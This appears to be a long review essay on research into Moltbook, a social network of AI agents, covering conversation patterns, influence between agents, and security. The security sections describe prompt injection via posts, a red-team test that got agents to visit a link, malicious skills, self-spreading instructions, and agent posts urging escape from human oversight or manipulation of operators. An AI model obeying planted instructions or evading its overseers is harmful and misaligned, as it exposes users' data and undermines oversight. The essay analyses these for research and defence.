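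De Marzo and colleagues' evidence on threads matters more, because it shows that some replying to replies is normal in larger threads without flooding. Among discussions with 25 to 99 comments, only 13.2% were completely flat, and the median depth was 3, counting from 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat, which is compatible with this result because they included every thread with at least one comment, and a thread with a single comment has to be flat. The spam filter also makes a large difference, since the posts it removed held about half of all stored comments.

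Discussions among agents stay shallow as they grow. A thread with 90 comments mostly has more agents replying to the post than a thread with 30, and its chains of replies are hardly any longer. Even a long chain doesn't establish that two agents were talking, since an agent can reply to its own comment.

### Sharing skills and passing judgment

Chen and colleagues studied Moltbook as an informal learning community, where agents might pass on practical knowledge. They found posts that would help a reader with the same problem. One agent described how it built a tool that turned a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast. Another post reported that a scan of 286 downloadable skills had found one, disguised as a weather tool, that stole stored credentials.

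Yet the agents made 8.9 statements for every question in the first phase of the study and 9.7 in the last, even though questions drew more comments. About 93% of comments were top-level, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "parallel monologue". They warn that their data may exaggerate this pattern, because the site returned only the first 100 comments on each post and early comments are more likely to be top-level. But the share was almost the same in the final week, when most posts had fewer than 100 comments and the cap had little effect.

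Gossip is a harder test, because among people it spreads information and binds groups together. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. It defined gossip as talk that passes judgment on someone who isn't part of the conversation. Leaving out gossip about human celebrities, it found gossip in 13.8% of sampled PTT posts and 2.3% of sampled Moltbook posts. More than half of the Moltbook sample was token-minting text, and without it the agents' rate rises to 5.3%. People therefore gossiped about 6 times as often as agents, or 2.6 times as often if the token-minting posts are excluded.

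About 65% of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and 22% was about their own operators. When agents gave a source for a judgment of another agent, they most often cited a quotation, screenshot or log. People on PTT usually relied on what they had seen or experienced. But nearly all their gossip about peers was about partners and exes, so the topic may explain the difference.

Human and agent threads differed most clearly in how often someone challenged the judgment. Among threads with a relevant reply, this happened in 65.1% of human threads and 21.3% of agent threads. When an early reply agreed with the judgment, no one later challenged it in 83.6% of agent threads, against 44.7% of human threads. Agent threads are shorter, which leaves less room for dissent, but a large gap remained among threads with at least three relevant replies (65.5% against 27.8%).

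This comparison uses 61 agent threads, 13 of which contained a challenge. A language model did the coding, and two human annotators often disagreed with it about which Moltbook replies were off-topic. After correcting for the errors they measured, Hua and colleagues estimate the gap in challenges at 1.5 to 3.6 times. They conclude that agents reproduce the informational side of gossip, but leave open whether the agents' gossip does anything for relationships. That caution seems right, because agreeing with someone can be a way of bonding.

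### Whether people are a fair comparison

Some of the human baselines in these papers don't match what the researchers measured on Moltbook. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues compare reply reciprocity with a 22% figure for Twitter that describes accounts following each other. Following someone back takes one click and lasts until someone undoes it, whereas each reply has to be written. Baselines for Reddit also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues put the share of comments that reply to other comments at 30% to 50%, while *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found 66.3% in five Reddit communities that it matched with similar ones on Moltbook.

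The matched comparison is the better one, and it favours the illusion claim. Only 6.4% of comments in the Moltbook communities were below the top level, and the gap was large in all five pairs, whose subjects ranged from philosophy to building things. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) also found deeper threads on Reddit when it applied the same measures to both sites over the same period, although it could match only 2.34% of Moltbook's threads with Reddit ones. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares the two sites directly and reports less reciprocity on Moltbook. The human baselines are too imprecise to show exactly how much less agents converse, but the finding that they converse less is well supported.

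In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) object to comparing agents with people because the two have different motivations and communication styles. The objection has some merit. People ask follow-up questions partly because the first comment was short. Moltbook comments average 68 words, compared with 34 for people on Reddit (*AI-human hybrid conversations*, 2026), so there may be less left to ask. But anyone who calls Moltbook a society is already comparing it with human ones, so it is reasonable to test that claim by making the comparison.

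A more serious limit is that almost all the evidence for the illusion comes from Moltbook's first six weeks. The site was growing quickly and full of spam, and its checklist didn't put replying to comments on an agent's own posts first until about 1 March. De Marzo and colleagues have data up to October, but they don't report reciprocity. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also questions how much of the activity was the agents' own, and that doubt applies to these reply patterns too.

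Agents can behave quite differently outside Moltbook. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers ran the same simulated world repeatedly and let its agents contact each other freely. Almost all of them made contact in the first hours, then became more selective, and by 65 hours the connected core was a few pairs. Reciprocity in direct messages averaged 0.82. Direct messages are likely to get more replies than posts in a public feed because each has a single recipient, and a simulation can't show what agents do on a live site. Still, the result makes it hard to treat hollow interaction as a general property of AI agents. The evidence supports the narrower claim that agents on Moltbook in early 2026 produced far more social-sounding text than actual conversation.

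### Information without relationships

Agents may also have learned from each other despite low reciprocity. A warning about a malicious skill is useful to an agent that reads it, even if it doesn't reply. People likewise learn from reference works and product reviews, usually without writing to the authors.

Reply counts can't detect this kind of exchange, because reading leaves no public trace. If a hundred agents read the warning about the fake weather tool and checked their own skills, the network would look the same as if none had. Chen and colleagues say they could not measure whether agents learned from the posts in the study. To find out, researchers would need to test whether reading a post changed an agent's later behaviour.

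## What shapes agents' behaviour and whether they influence one another

To tell whether reading a post changed an agent's later behaviour, researchers must separate the post's effect from other influences. On Moltbook, the main ones are the language model's defaults, such as an agreeable tone; the platform's instruction files; the ranking and votes that affect which posts an agent reads; and the agent's operator.

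Outsiders can't easily separate these causes by watching the site, because persona files are stored on operators' own machines and only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile. But Moltbook changed its instruction files several times in its first weeks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after those changes.

### What happened when the instructions changed

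They compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's skill.md, heartbeat.md and rules.md files, dated 30 January to 5 March, and found six changes. For each change, they compared the seven days before with the seven days after, but they had only four days of data after the last one.

| Date | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Nothing visible |
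| 5 February | Gap between checks cut from four hours to 30 minutes | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Rule against crypto promotion in the general community | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | Posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
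| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Posting volume, commenting and spam shifted within days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues call these behaviours instruction-driven. Other behaviours, which they call model-driven, persisted through all six changes. Most agents still described themselves in much the same way, with 62% of profiles mentioning AI or technology. They also kept their flattering tone, used similar vocabulary in every community, and rarely returned to their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work but soft guidance doesn't.

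The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because other things changed in the same weeks and there was no comparison group. Four coordinated accounts flooded the platform with comments on 5 February. Four days later, *MoltNet* counts 356,389 posts minting tokens, 96% of that day's total. The end of the comment flood and the surge in posts could by themselves explain why the share of posts with a comment collapsed.

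The limits on new agents are the strongest evidence that hard constraints shape behaviour, but they probably don't explain most of the drop in activity. Nearly all of that drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per agent on the first day to 0.4, while posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57. Agents that reached the comment limit would have stopped at 20, so most new agents probably weren't trying to comment at all. Many may have been minting bots. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the limit of three, so either Moltbook didn't fully enforce the limit or the study counted an agent's first day differently.

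The crypto rule looks weaker still. Crypto posts fell by 83%, but their share of the general community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Those shares imply that all other posts there fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, so crypto posts fell only slightly more than the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the rule a content filter, but the change they quote is a sentence in the skill file asking agents not to make such posts.

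### Why a limit can work where advice fails

Still, enforced limits probably work better than advice. Moltbook's server applies a limit when the API call arrives, so the limit holds whatever text the model has generated, and even if a script sent the call. Advice has an effect only if it is in the model's context when the model chooses an action and it outweighs the persona, the feed and the other instructions.

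Whether agents follow advice may also depend on where it appears. An agent reads the skill file when it joins, but fetches the heartbeat checklist repeatedly. Moltbook recommended upvoting in the skill file from early on, yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents skipped upvoting because it wasn't a step in the checklist. Agents may treat examples as instructions too. Every sample post in the archived files went to the general community, which received 63.4% of all posts.

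The March checklist was a chance to test this because it made upvoting an explicit instruction and gave replies priority. The changes in the first four days were small and mixed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Authors took part in 12.7% of their threads, down from 13.1%.

The drop in posting after the new checklist doesn't fit the division between constraints and advice either, because Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to a piece of advice, the line telling agents not to post merely because time had passed. Some of the drop may also have been the late-February surge wearing off, since posting fell to 17,616 a day, still above the 12,176 of the week before the surge. The six changes show that activity on Moltbook can shift quickly, but not how much of each shift the files caused.

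### The model, the feed and the operator

The evidence that the model's defaults shape agents' behaviour is mostly that some behaviours stayed the same after the six changes. This evidence is weak because none of those changes was aimed at profiles or tone. Zerhoudi and colleagues also attribute agents' absence from their own threads to the model in one place and to the old checklist in another. A proper test would give different models the same instructions and persona.

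Ranking seems to have a lot to do with which agents meet. Ning Li classified 67,836 first contacts between pairs of agents and attributed 85.9% to new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, 0.8% to mentions, and 0.5% to trending posts. Li inferred these categories from vote counts, without seeing each agent's feed. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within a minute of the post, which also suggests that agents mostly respond to the newest posts. Votes have little to do with a post's content; the correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.063. Research on how agents respond to ranking is only beginning. In June, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reported no known earlier study of agents as consumers of recommended content.

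Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' profiles share only 1.9% of their vocabulary with their owners' profiles on X, and concluded that the owner's identity has no measurable effect. Operators could still shape behaviour, because they steer agents through persona files and commands, not through their own biographies on X. The minting posts suggest that operators have a large effect. These posts made up 64.1% of posts in the general community, and without them its share of the whole site falls from 63% to about 23%. Operators running minting bots therefore explain much of the concentration of posts in that community, which the sample posts in the instruction files had seemed to explain.

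### Measuring whether agents change one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for socialisation among AI agents. They define it as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. After removing posts that appeared more than 1,000 times, they studied 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February.

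Most of their measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, so posts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated.

**Convergence.** If agents were becoming more alike, their posts should become more similar. The average of each day's posts settled within days and then hardly moved, but individual posts stayed far apart. Posts grew closer to their ten nearest neighbours only during the first three days. The stable average isn't evidence that agents influence one another, because thousands of agents posting on a fixed mix of topics would produce it without reading each other's posts.

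**Individual drift.** Li, Li and Zhou took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the average of the first half of its posts with the average of the second half. The differences were modest and had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it. The busiest agents drifted least, though this may be partly because averaging more posts removes more random variation.

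To test whether agents on Moltbook respond to votes, researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for instance, ten. They identified the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 30% in each group, then checked whether the next group was closer to the high scorers and further from the low scorers. For example, if an agent's average distance from its high scorers falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and its distance from its low scorers rises from 0.38 to 0.40, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Across real agents, net progress centred on zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The shuffling is a useful control, but the test would miss a weak response because more than half of Moltbook posts get no upvotes, so an agent's best and worst posts often differ by very little.

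**Response to other posts.** When an agent commented on a post, the researchers measured how similar that post was to up to 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and up to 20 from after it. The change in similarity again centred on zero, as it did for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. An agent needs about 40 posts in under two weeks to fill both sets, so this result mostly describes very busy accounts, some of which may not read what they comment on.

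To see whether any agents gained lasting influence, researchers ranked them each day with PageRank, which scores an account highly when other high-scoring accounts reply to it. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, five of those got comments naming any account or post, and only one got valid recommendations. The low response rate is weak evidence about shared memory, since about two-thirds of all posts were getting no comments by mid-February. The invalid recommendations are better evidence that agents had no shared sense of which accounts were influential.

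### The evidence that agents do respond

*MoltNet* followed 148,335 agents through 28 February and concluded that they respond to upvotes and uphold community norms, and that conflict spreads among them.

To test whether upvotes affect posting, the researchers calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its highest-scoring one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with little. The researchers take this to mean that rewards increase posting. But even for an agent that ignores votes, the expected share depends on how many posts it has. If each of its *n* posts is equally likely to be the top one, the expected share is (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*, which is 33% for three posts and 49% for fifty. Low-karma agents probably have fewer posts, so much of the difference could arise without any response to votes. The top agents' 60% could reflect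 the site's history. Posts averaged about eight upvotes in Li's first two weeks of data, against 2.4 over Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40 days, so an agent's highest-scoring post would tend to come early.

*MoltNet* also found that agents' posts became less similar to their stated personas after their top-scoring post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the 9,214 agents tested showed a decline. But similarity also fell over agents' first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, and the study did not compare top-scoring posts with randomly chosen ones. The minting wave could explain some of the fall if minting posts stayed in the sample, because their text does not resemble any agent's persona.

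A language model judged that 130 of 189 communities had at least one clear norm, meaning a recurring pattern of posts, though a template that bots copy would also count. Agents objected when minting posts spread into communities about other things. Of 886 posts discussing the minting, 305 were complaints, including one that read "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in 30 communities that the minting posts hadn't reached. These agents were responding to what others did, but there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts, and the study doesn't show that the complaints changed anything.

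The clearest link between one agent's text and another's is in hostility. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile early comment, 25.9% of replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The subject of a thread may explain part of this, since a contentious topic could draw hostility from agents that never read each other's comments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise warns that reply links show association, not cause.

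### A test with images

AI-Gram is an image-sharing network where software runs every account and people can only like posts, so there is no doubt about who is posting. Shin (2026), in *AI-Gram*, gave each of 1,007 agents a written persona with a visual style, such as pixel art or charcoal drawing. On each visit, an agent built on GPT-4o sees recent posts and chooses an action, and a separate image model draws any picture the agent requests. No algorithm ranks the feed, which consists of posts from accounts the agent follows plus up to ten random posts.

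Shin measured whether an agent's images were closer in style to those of its contacts than to those of random agents three days later. The average difference was 0.0011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0028 to 0.0048, so there was no detectable drift. However, images from agents that interacted were about 20% more similar than images from agents that didn't, which should have pushed the difference above zero even without drift. Shin considers the null result conservative for that reason, but the measure may be too insensitive. It compares an agent with the average of its contacts, and averages of many varied styles look much alike.

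Agents did pick up subjects from one another. When one agent posted a heraldic lion, others replied with lions in their own styles, from graphic novel to art deco. Shin found 498 such chains, one of them 60 images long, and consecutive images were more alike than random pairs (similarity scores of 0.702 and 0.626). An agent can therefore respond closely to another agent's image and still show no change in style days later.

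Shin attributes the stable styles to three design features: the persona comes first in everything the model reads, agents don't build up memories of one another, and the image model never receives the social context directly. The result may not hold for agents built differently.

### What the reply half-lives mean

Ning Li claimed that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another. Li treated accounts with irregular timing as human-influenced and compared the threads they started with those started by accounts with regular timing. Li reported half-lives of 0.58 reply levels for the first group and 0.72 for the second.

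A half-life is the distance over which a quantity falls by half. With a half-life of 0.58 levels, the share left after one level is 0.5^(1 ÷ 0.58), or about 30%, and after two levels about 9%. With 0.72, the shares are about 38% and 15%. The quantity Li reports for each level is the average number of words:

| Thread started by | Original post | First reply level | Second reply level |
|---|---|---|---|
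| Irregular accounts, observed | 119 | 65 | 16 |
| Irregular accounts, from half-life | 119 | 36 | 11 |
| Regular accounts, observed | 67 | 68 | 38 |
| Regular accounts, from half-life | 67 | 26 | 10 |

The curves fit badly, especially for regular accounts, whose threads didn't get shorter at the first level. Word count also doesn't measure human influence, because comments are usually shorter than posts and a reply's length doesn't show whether it keeps a person's idea. Promotional language, which is closer to what an operator might inject, rose from 21.8% of posts to 27.8% of first-level replies, then fell to 7.2% at the second level.

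Only 267 threads reached the second level, out of 226,938 posts, so a rate of decay over several levels describes very few conversations. Because of this and the doubtful timing labels, the half-lives are close to meaningless as evidence about how human influence spreads.

### Influence over minutes, days and weeks

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different time scales. Within a single visit, the post an agent is answering is part of the model's input, so it can easily affect the reply. The lion chains show this, and hostile threads may too. To last for days, influence would have to persist after the visit ends, and neither Li, Li and Zhou nor Shin detected that it did.

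Communities can change over several weeks even if the individual agents in them don't. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 Moltbook communities over about 18 weeks to early May. The communities' vocabularies grew further apart, and posts became significantly more alike within 12 communities and less alike within eight. Yet agents that stayed for a long time didn't change how they wrote. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. The resemblance may reflect topics more than language, because an agent that posts about payments in a payments community will match it from the start. Still, these findings explain how *MoltNet* could find recurring community patterns without individual agents adapting to them.

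Votes may contribute to this sorting, but probably only a little. In the same study, posts that were 0.1 more similar to their community had scores (plus one) only about 3% higher.

Studies disagree about whether upvotes influence agents' behaviour. *MoltNet* reports that votes change what agents write and how often, while Li, Li and Zhou found that votes don't affect content. The second result is more convincing because the study includes a random comparison, although it covers less than two weeks and can't rule out a small effect.

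### What memory, tasks and stronger models could change

Whether a Moltbook agent has lasting memory depends on its operator's settings, and none of these studies compared agents with and without it. With longer memory, an agent could accumulate many small influences or learn which accounts give good advice. It might also hold more firmly to its own earlier style.

Real tasks would give agents a reason to pay attention to one another. On Moltbook, it matters little whether an agent learns from a reply, but an agent buying something for its user could make a better or worse choice by trusting another agent's review. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* cites experiments in which agents with low confidence changed their choices when their peers seemed very sure. So agents that barely affect each other in a public feed could still influence each other to make bad purchases.

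AI-Gram used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so its results may not carry over to current models. Stronger models might use other agents' posts more intelligently, or they might follow their personas more faithfully and drift even less.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, from November 2026, proposes letting researchers vary features such as autonomy and governance as settings, but it doesn't run an experiment that does this. On a platform like AI-Gram, researchers could run identical copies of an agent, show a particular post to a random half, give some copies lasting memory, and compare what they all produce a week later.

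## How harmful content and instructions pass between agents

A scam post on Moltbook usually wastes a few seconds of a human reader's time, but an agent that reads it may hold API keys and have access to its user's email. The agent's language model receives the post in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Aziz Si Mohammed, an engineer at the login-security company Okta, argues in Le Monde Informatique's *Quand les agents IA échappent au contrôle* that a model has no built-in ability to tell a command from content.

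Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applies the term to OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook meets all three conditions. The security company Palo Alto Networks adds persistent memory as a fourth danger. An attacker can plant an instruction in harmless-looking pieces, which the agent saves to its memory files and acts on much later.

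### From a post to an action

A harmful instruction can do damage only if an agent fetches a post containing it, the model accepts it, and the agent is able to carry it out. If the agent then reposts it, other agents may go through the same steps. The security company Zenity tested this on the live Moltbook site by publishing posts that linked to its own website and counting the visits (Zenity Labs, *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*).

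The hardest part for Zenity Labs was getting agents to read its posts. Old posts stayed at the top of the "hot" feed for weeks, and new posts lasted five to ten minutes at best in the "new" feed before crypto spam pushed them out. An agent that checks every 30 minutes has at most a one-in-three chance of fetching a post that stays visible for ten minutes. Moltbook also limited new accounts to one post every two hours and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Zenity Labs got around these limits by running several accounts and varying the text.

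To find out what models would accept, the researchers showed altered copies of the feed to their own test agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for engagement. They responded much better to first-person stories, open questions, and talk of heartbeats and skills. So a model's training stops some attacks, but mainly the obvious ones.

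In under a week on the live site, the link drew about 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity counts each address as an agent, which is only approximate because several agents can share an address, an agent's address can change, and a web crawler or a curious person could also have followed the link. More importantly, opening a link is an ordinary part of browsing, so the test shows that a stranger can get many agents to visit a website, but not that the same agents would have handed over a password.

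Limits on what an agent can do are probably the most dependable protection, because they work even when the model follows a malicious instruction. An agent without email access can't forward emails, and one that must ask before running a command lets the user refuse. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) argue for protecting the model, memory, skills and tools together, because a failure in the model can spread to everything connected to it.

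Some agents republished variations of Zenity's posts. A filter for duplicates does little to stop this, because a language model can easily reword what it passes on. In *AgentWorm* (2026), researchers made self-copying instructions spread between unmodified OpenClaw agents on a testbed. To keep spreading on Moltbook, an instruction would probably have to get into a file that agents reread, since studies of the site have found little sign that a post affects an agent days later.

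### Malicious skills

A malicious skill gives an attacker a more direct route to an agent than a post does. The agent may see a post among many others during a single visit, but it loads an installed skill as guidance for a task and may run the skill's scripts with all its own privileges. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a skill can do harm through malicious code or through written instructions to do something harmful. In the study's example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets contains a malicious instruction disguised as a validation step, which a scanner that checks only code would miss.

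Agents and their users find skills on hubs such as ClawHub, the main one for OpenClaw. In an early audit, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, and it later raised the count to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February, a second security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. A publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings.

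Most of these skills delivered ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% claimed the user or agent had to install something else first, which was the malware. The sample mostly reflects a few large campaigns, so it doesn't show everything attackers could do. Two of the skills used a method more specific to agents, rewriting the description of what the agent is.

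Later audits found much lower rates of malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) screened the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April, flagged 2,473 as suspicious, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or just under 1%. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records. The hub had evidently become cleaner, but the fall from 12% to 1% exaggerates the change, because the audits used different methods and the April screen will have missed some malicious skills. Removing a skill from the hub also doesn't necessarily remove it from the computers of people who installed it.

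The technology company Cisco reported a much larger figure, with at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 skills. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign of risk, but a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and most vulnerable skills presumably come from honest developers.

### How much of Moltbook is harmful

*When Agents Talk*, produced by the company 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model first sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then assigned nearly all the harmful ones to three categories:

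| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, such as harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority or fear appeals | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams or theft of credentials | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful but uncategorised | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful | 41,793 | 18.28% |

The 18.28% figure depends mostly on the manipulative category, which is the least reliable. When experts reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too many posts. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious.

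Two accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote 7,179 of the posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model classified all 7,179 as harmful, they make up 17% of the harmful total, and 15.6% of the remaining posts are harmful.

Some of the malicious posts imitated system messages to get agents to upvote or follow an account. Others asked for API keys, offered untrusted skills, or gave setup steps that would run hidden commands on the user's computer. Still others promised cheap access to a language model through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read everything the agent sent. These posts often appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and trading, so an agent could come across them without visiting a suspicious community.

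10a Labs also reports 74 classes of malicious behaviour, which are groups of posts with similar meanings rather than 74 different techniques. The largest is trading-signal scams from two accounts, and the second-largest is misinformation about the collapse of civilisation.

### Why the prevalence figures differ

Zhang and colleagues report that 28.7% of posts touched on safety-related themes. This is higher than 10a Labs' 18.28% mainly because their themes include consciousness, ethics, and defence against attacks, so a post warning agents about a malicious skill would count. In a separate search for attacks, they found 15,915 instances among 483,065 posts and comments, or 3.3%.

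Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures are more comparable to 10a Labs', because they defined toxic, manipulative and malicious content in almost the same words. Yet they classified 27.6% of posts and comments as harmful and 7.2% as malicious, which is nearly five times 10a Labs' share. Their data covered a longer period and included comments, but their classification method probably also contributed to the difference. They gave each text the label of the example cluster it most resembled in meaning, and more than half of the items they labeled malicious were about economic topics. A message that mints a token may resemble a scam closely enough to get the same label.

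An earlier study, cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), found that 27% of 44,000 posts were harmful, but it does not appear to be independent support for the 27.6% reported by Zerhoudi and colleagues. They took their categories from that study and based their classifier on 44,376 labelled posts, apparently the same ones. The classifier may simply have reproduced the way the earlier study labelled harm.

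### Attack types, replies and leaks

Zhang and colleagues classified 61.5% of the attacks they detected as "API injection", 31.9% as social engineering, and 3.7% as prompt injection. They don't define API injection, but it presumably covers text containing API commands, which agents also share for innocent reasons. Social engineering means manipulating the target instead of exploiting a flaw in software. One example urged agents to free themselves from "human chains" by questioning their safety guidelines.

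They conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, and *Got a Secret?* (2026) repeats this as an established finding. But the percentages count attempts, so they don't show which attack succeeds more often. Zenity's lab test is better evidence, since stories did work better than plain injections there. It also shows that the distinction means little for agents, because a persuasive story containing a link is both social engineering and a way to plant an instruction.

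Among replies to attack posts, 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings or reports, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% engaged with the post philosophically. Most of the rest were neutral. These replies fall well short of supporting Zhang and colleagues' inference that the training that makes agents thoughtful also makes them more vulnerable. Many of the most prominent attack posts were written as philosophy, so philosophical replies are unsurprising, and an agent can discuss a manifesto without obeying it. The replies also don't show how many attacks worked, because an agent that writes "done" may have done nothing, and one that follows a hidden instruction may not reply at all.

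The study also reports 25,376 potential security issues, but few of these are clearly leaked secrets. The total includes 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents and 6,128 references to system prompts, some of which just mention SOUL.md. The most serious category is 572 strings, from 101 agents, that look like API keys. Some could be placeholders or expired keys, and the study doesn't report how many worked. One agent accounts for 8,118 of the potential issues, nearly a third.

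### Whether attacks earn six times the engagement

Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, and concluded that Moltbook's ranking amplifies attacks. A few very high scores could produce that gap. The four highest-scoring posts, all of which the researchers labeled social engineering, had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each, for a total of 2.77 million.

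If all 15,915 attack instances were posts, their mean score of 309.3 would give a total of 4.92 million points, and the top four posts would account for 56% of that total. The other posts would average about 136 points, or 2.6 times the normal score.

However, the 15,915 instances include comments, so there were fewer attack posts. The study's mean scores for crypto and non-crypto posts imply that all 137,485 posts had about 8.5 million points in total. Given that total, averages of 309.3 points for attack posts and 51.3 for other posts imply that about 5,600 posts were attacks, with about 1.74 million points between them. The top four posts alone have more points than that. At most two of those four can therefore have been included as attacks in the sixfold figure, although the study describes all four as attacks.

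What remains after removing the four depends on how many of them were in the attack group:

| Top four posts in the attack group | Mean of other attack posts | Mean of other normal posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 to 78 | 40 to 41 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| One | 180 to 205 | 35 to 36 | 5.0 to 5.9 |
| None | 309 | 30 | 10.2 |

If two of the four posts were in the attack group, removing all four eliminates most of the gap. If none were, removing them widens the gap, because they had been raising the normal average. The published averages don't show which case is right, so removing them neither confirms nor refutes the sixfold claim.

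The bigger problem is that the scores are hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues observed only 27,269 agents. Silent accounts could also have voted, but one post with 1,023 comments had a score that would have required upvotes from about half of the 1.5 million accounts Moltbook then claimed. A known flaw more likely explains the scores. If one account sent many votes at once, the server could count several before registering that the account had voted. A post in the same dataset described this flaw and included working code. Three of the top four posts also came from accounts that Ning Li, in a separate study, identified as coordinated.

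In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which covers the same period and several more weeks, the highest score is 7,858 upvotes. Either Moltbook later corrected the inflated scores or the crawl missed the posts that had them. Either way, the original scores are not good evidence of what agents liked.

Attack posts also received more comments, with a mean of 8.0 against 3.8. Two posts the study gives as examples of attacks had 12,907 comments between them, more than a quarter of the estimated total for all attack posts, and without them the mean falls to about 5.7. Attack posts may well have drawn somewhat more comments than others, but about half the comments on the site were exact duplicates, so comment counts are a poor measure of how many agents paid attention.

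### Hostile talk about humans

In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied stereotypes about people in an archive of 1.08 million Moltbook posts exported in April. They searched for sentences that generalise about humans, such as claims that humans always or never do something, and found 17,343 candidates. They then used a language model to classify which ones expressed a stereotype and whether it was negative.

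In 5,248 sentences, the stereotype of humans concerned competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. Competence was the most common subject, at 68.5%, and the typical complaint was that humans are slow, fail to notice things, or can't understand. About 73% of the 5,248 sentences were negative. The study elsewhere reports a negative rate of 40% to 46%, probably because that figure includes another 5,695 sentences that describe humans in other ways and are mostly neutral.

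These figures don't mean that most agents dislike people. The candidate sentences came from only 1.4% of posts, and the search was designed to find generalisations. Using keywords, Zhang and colleagues found 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one. Calling humans slow is also far from hostile, and it is often true when they are compared with software.

Xu and colleagues found a small set of openly hostile posts. Some described users as operators to manipulate, for instance by staging bugs, and others portrayed humans as obsolete or human control as illegitimate. One called human supervision a leash and a security vulnerability, and two replies agreed. Because the researchers deliberately searched for such posts, these examples don't show how common they are.

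They also tested whether dehumanising labels such as "meatbags" spread. Of the 36 posts that used such a label and received comments, 11 had a comment that used the same kind of label. Five of the commenters who did so had never used one before. This is weak evidence of spreading hostility, since commenters often repeat a word from the post they are answering, even when they object to it.

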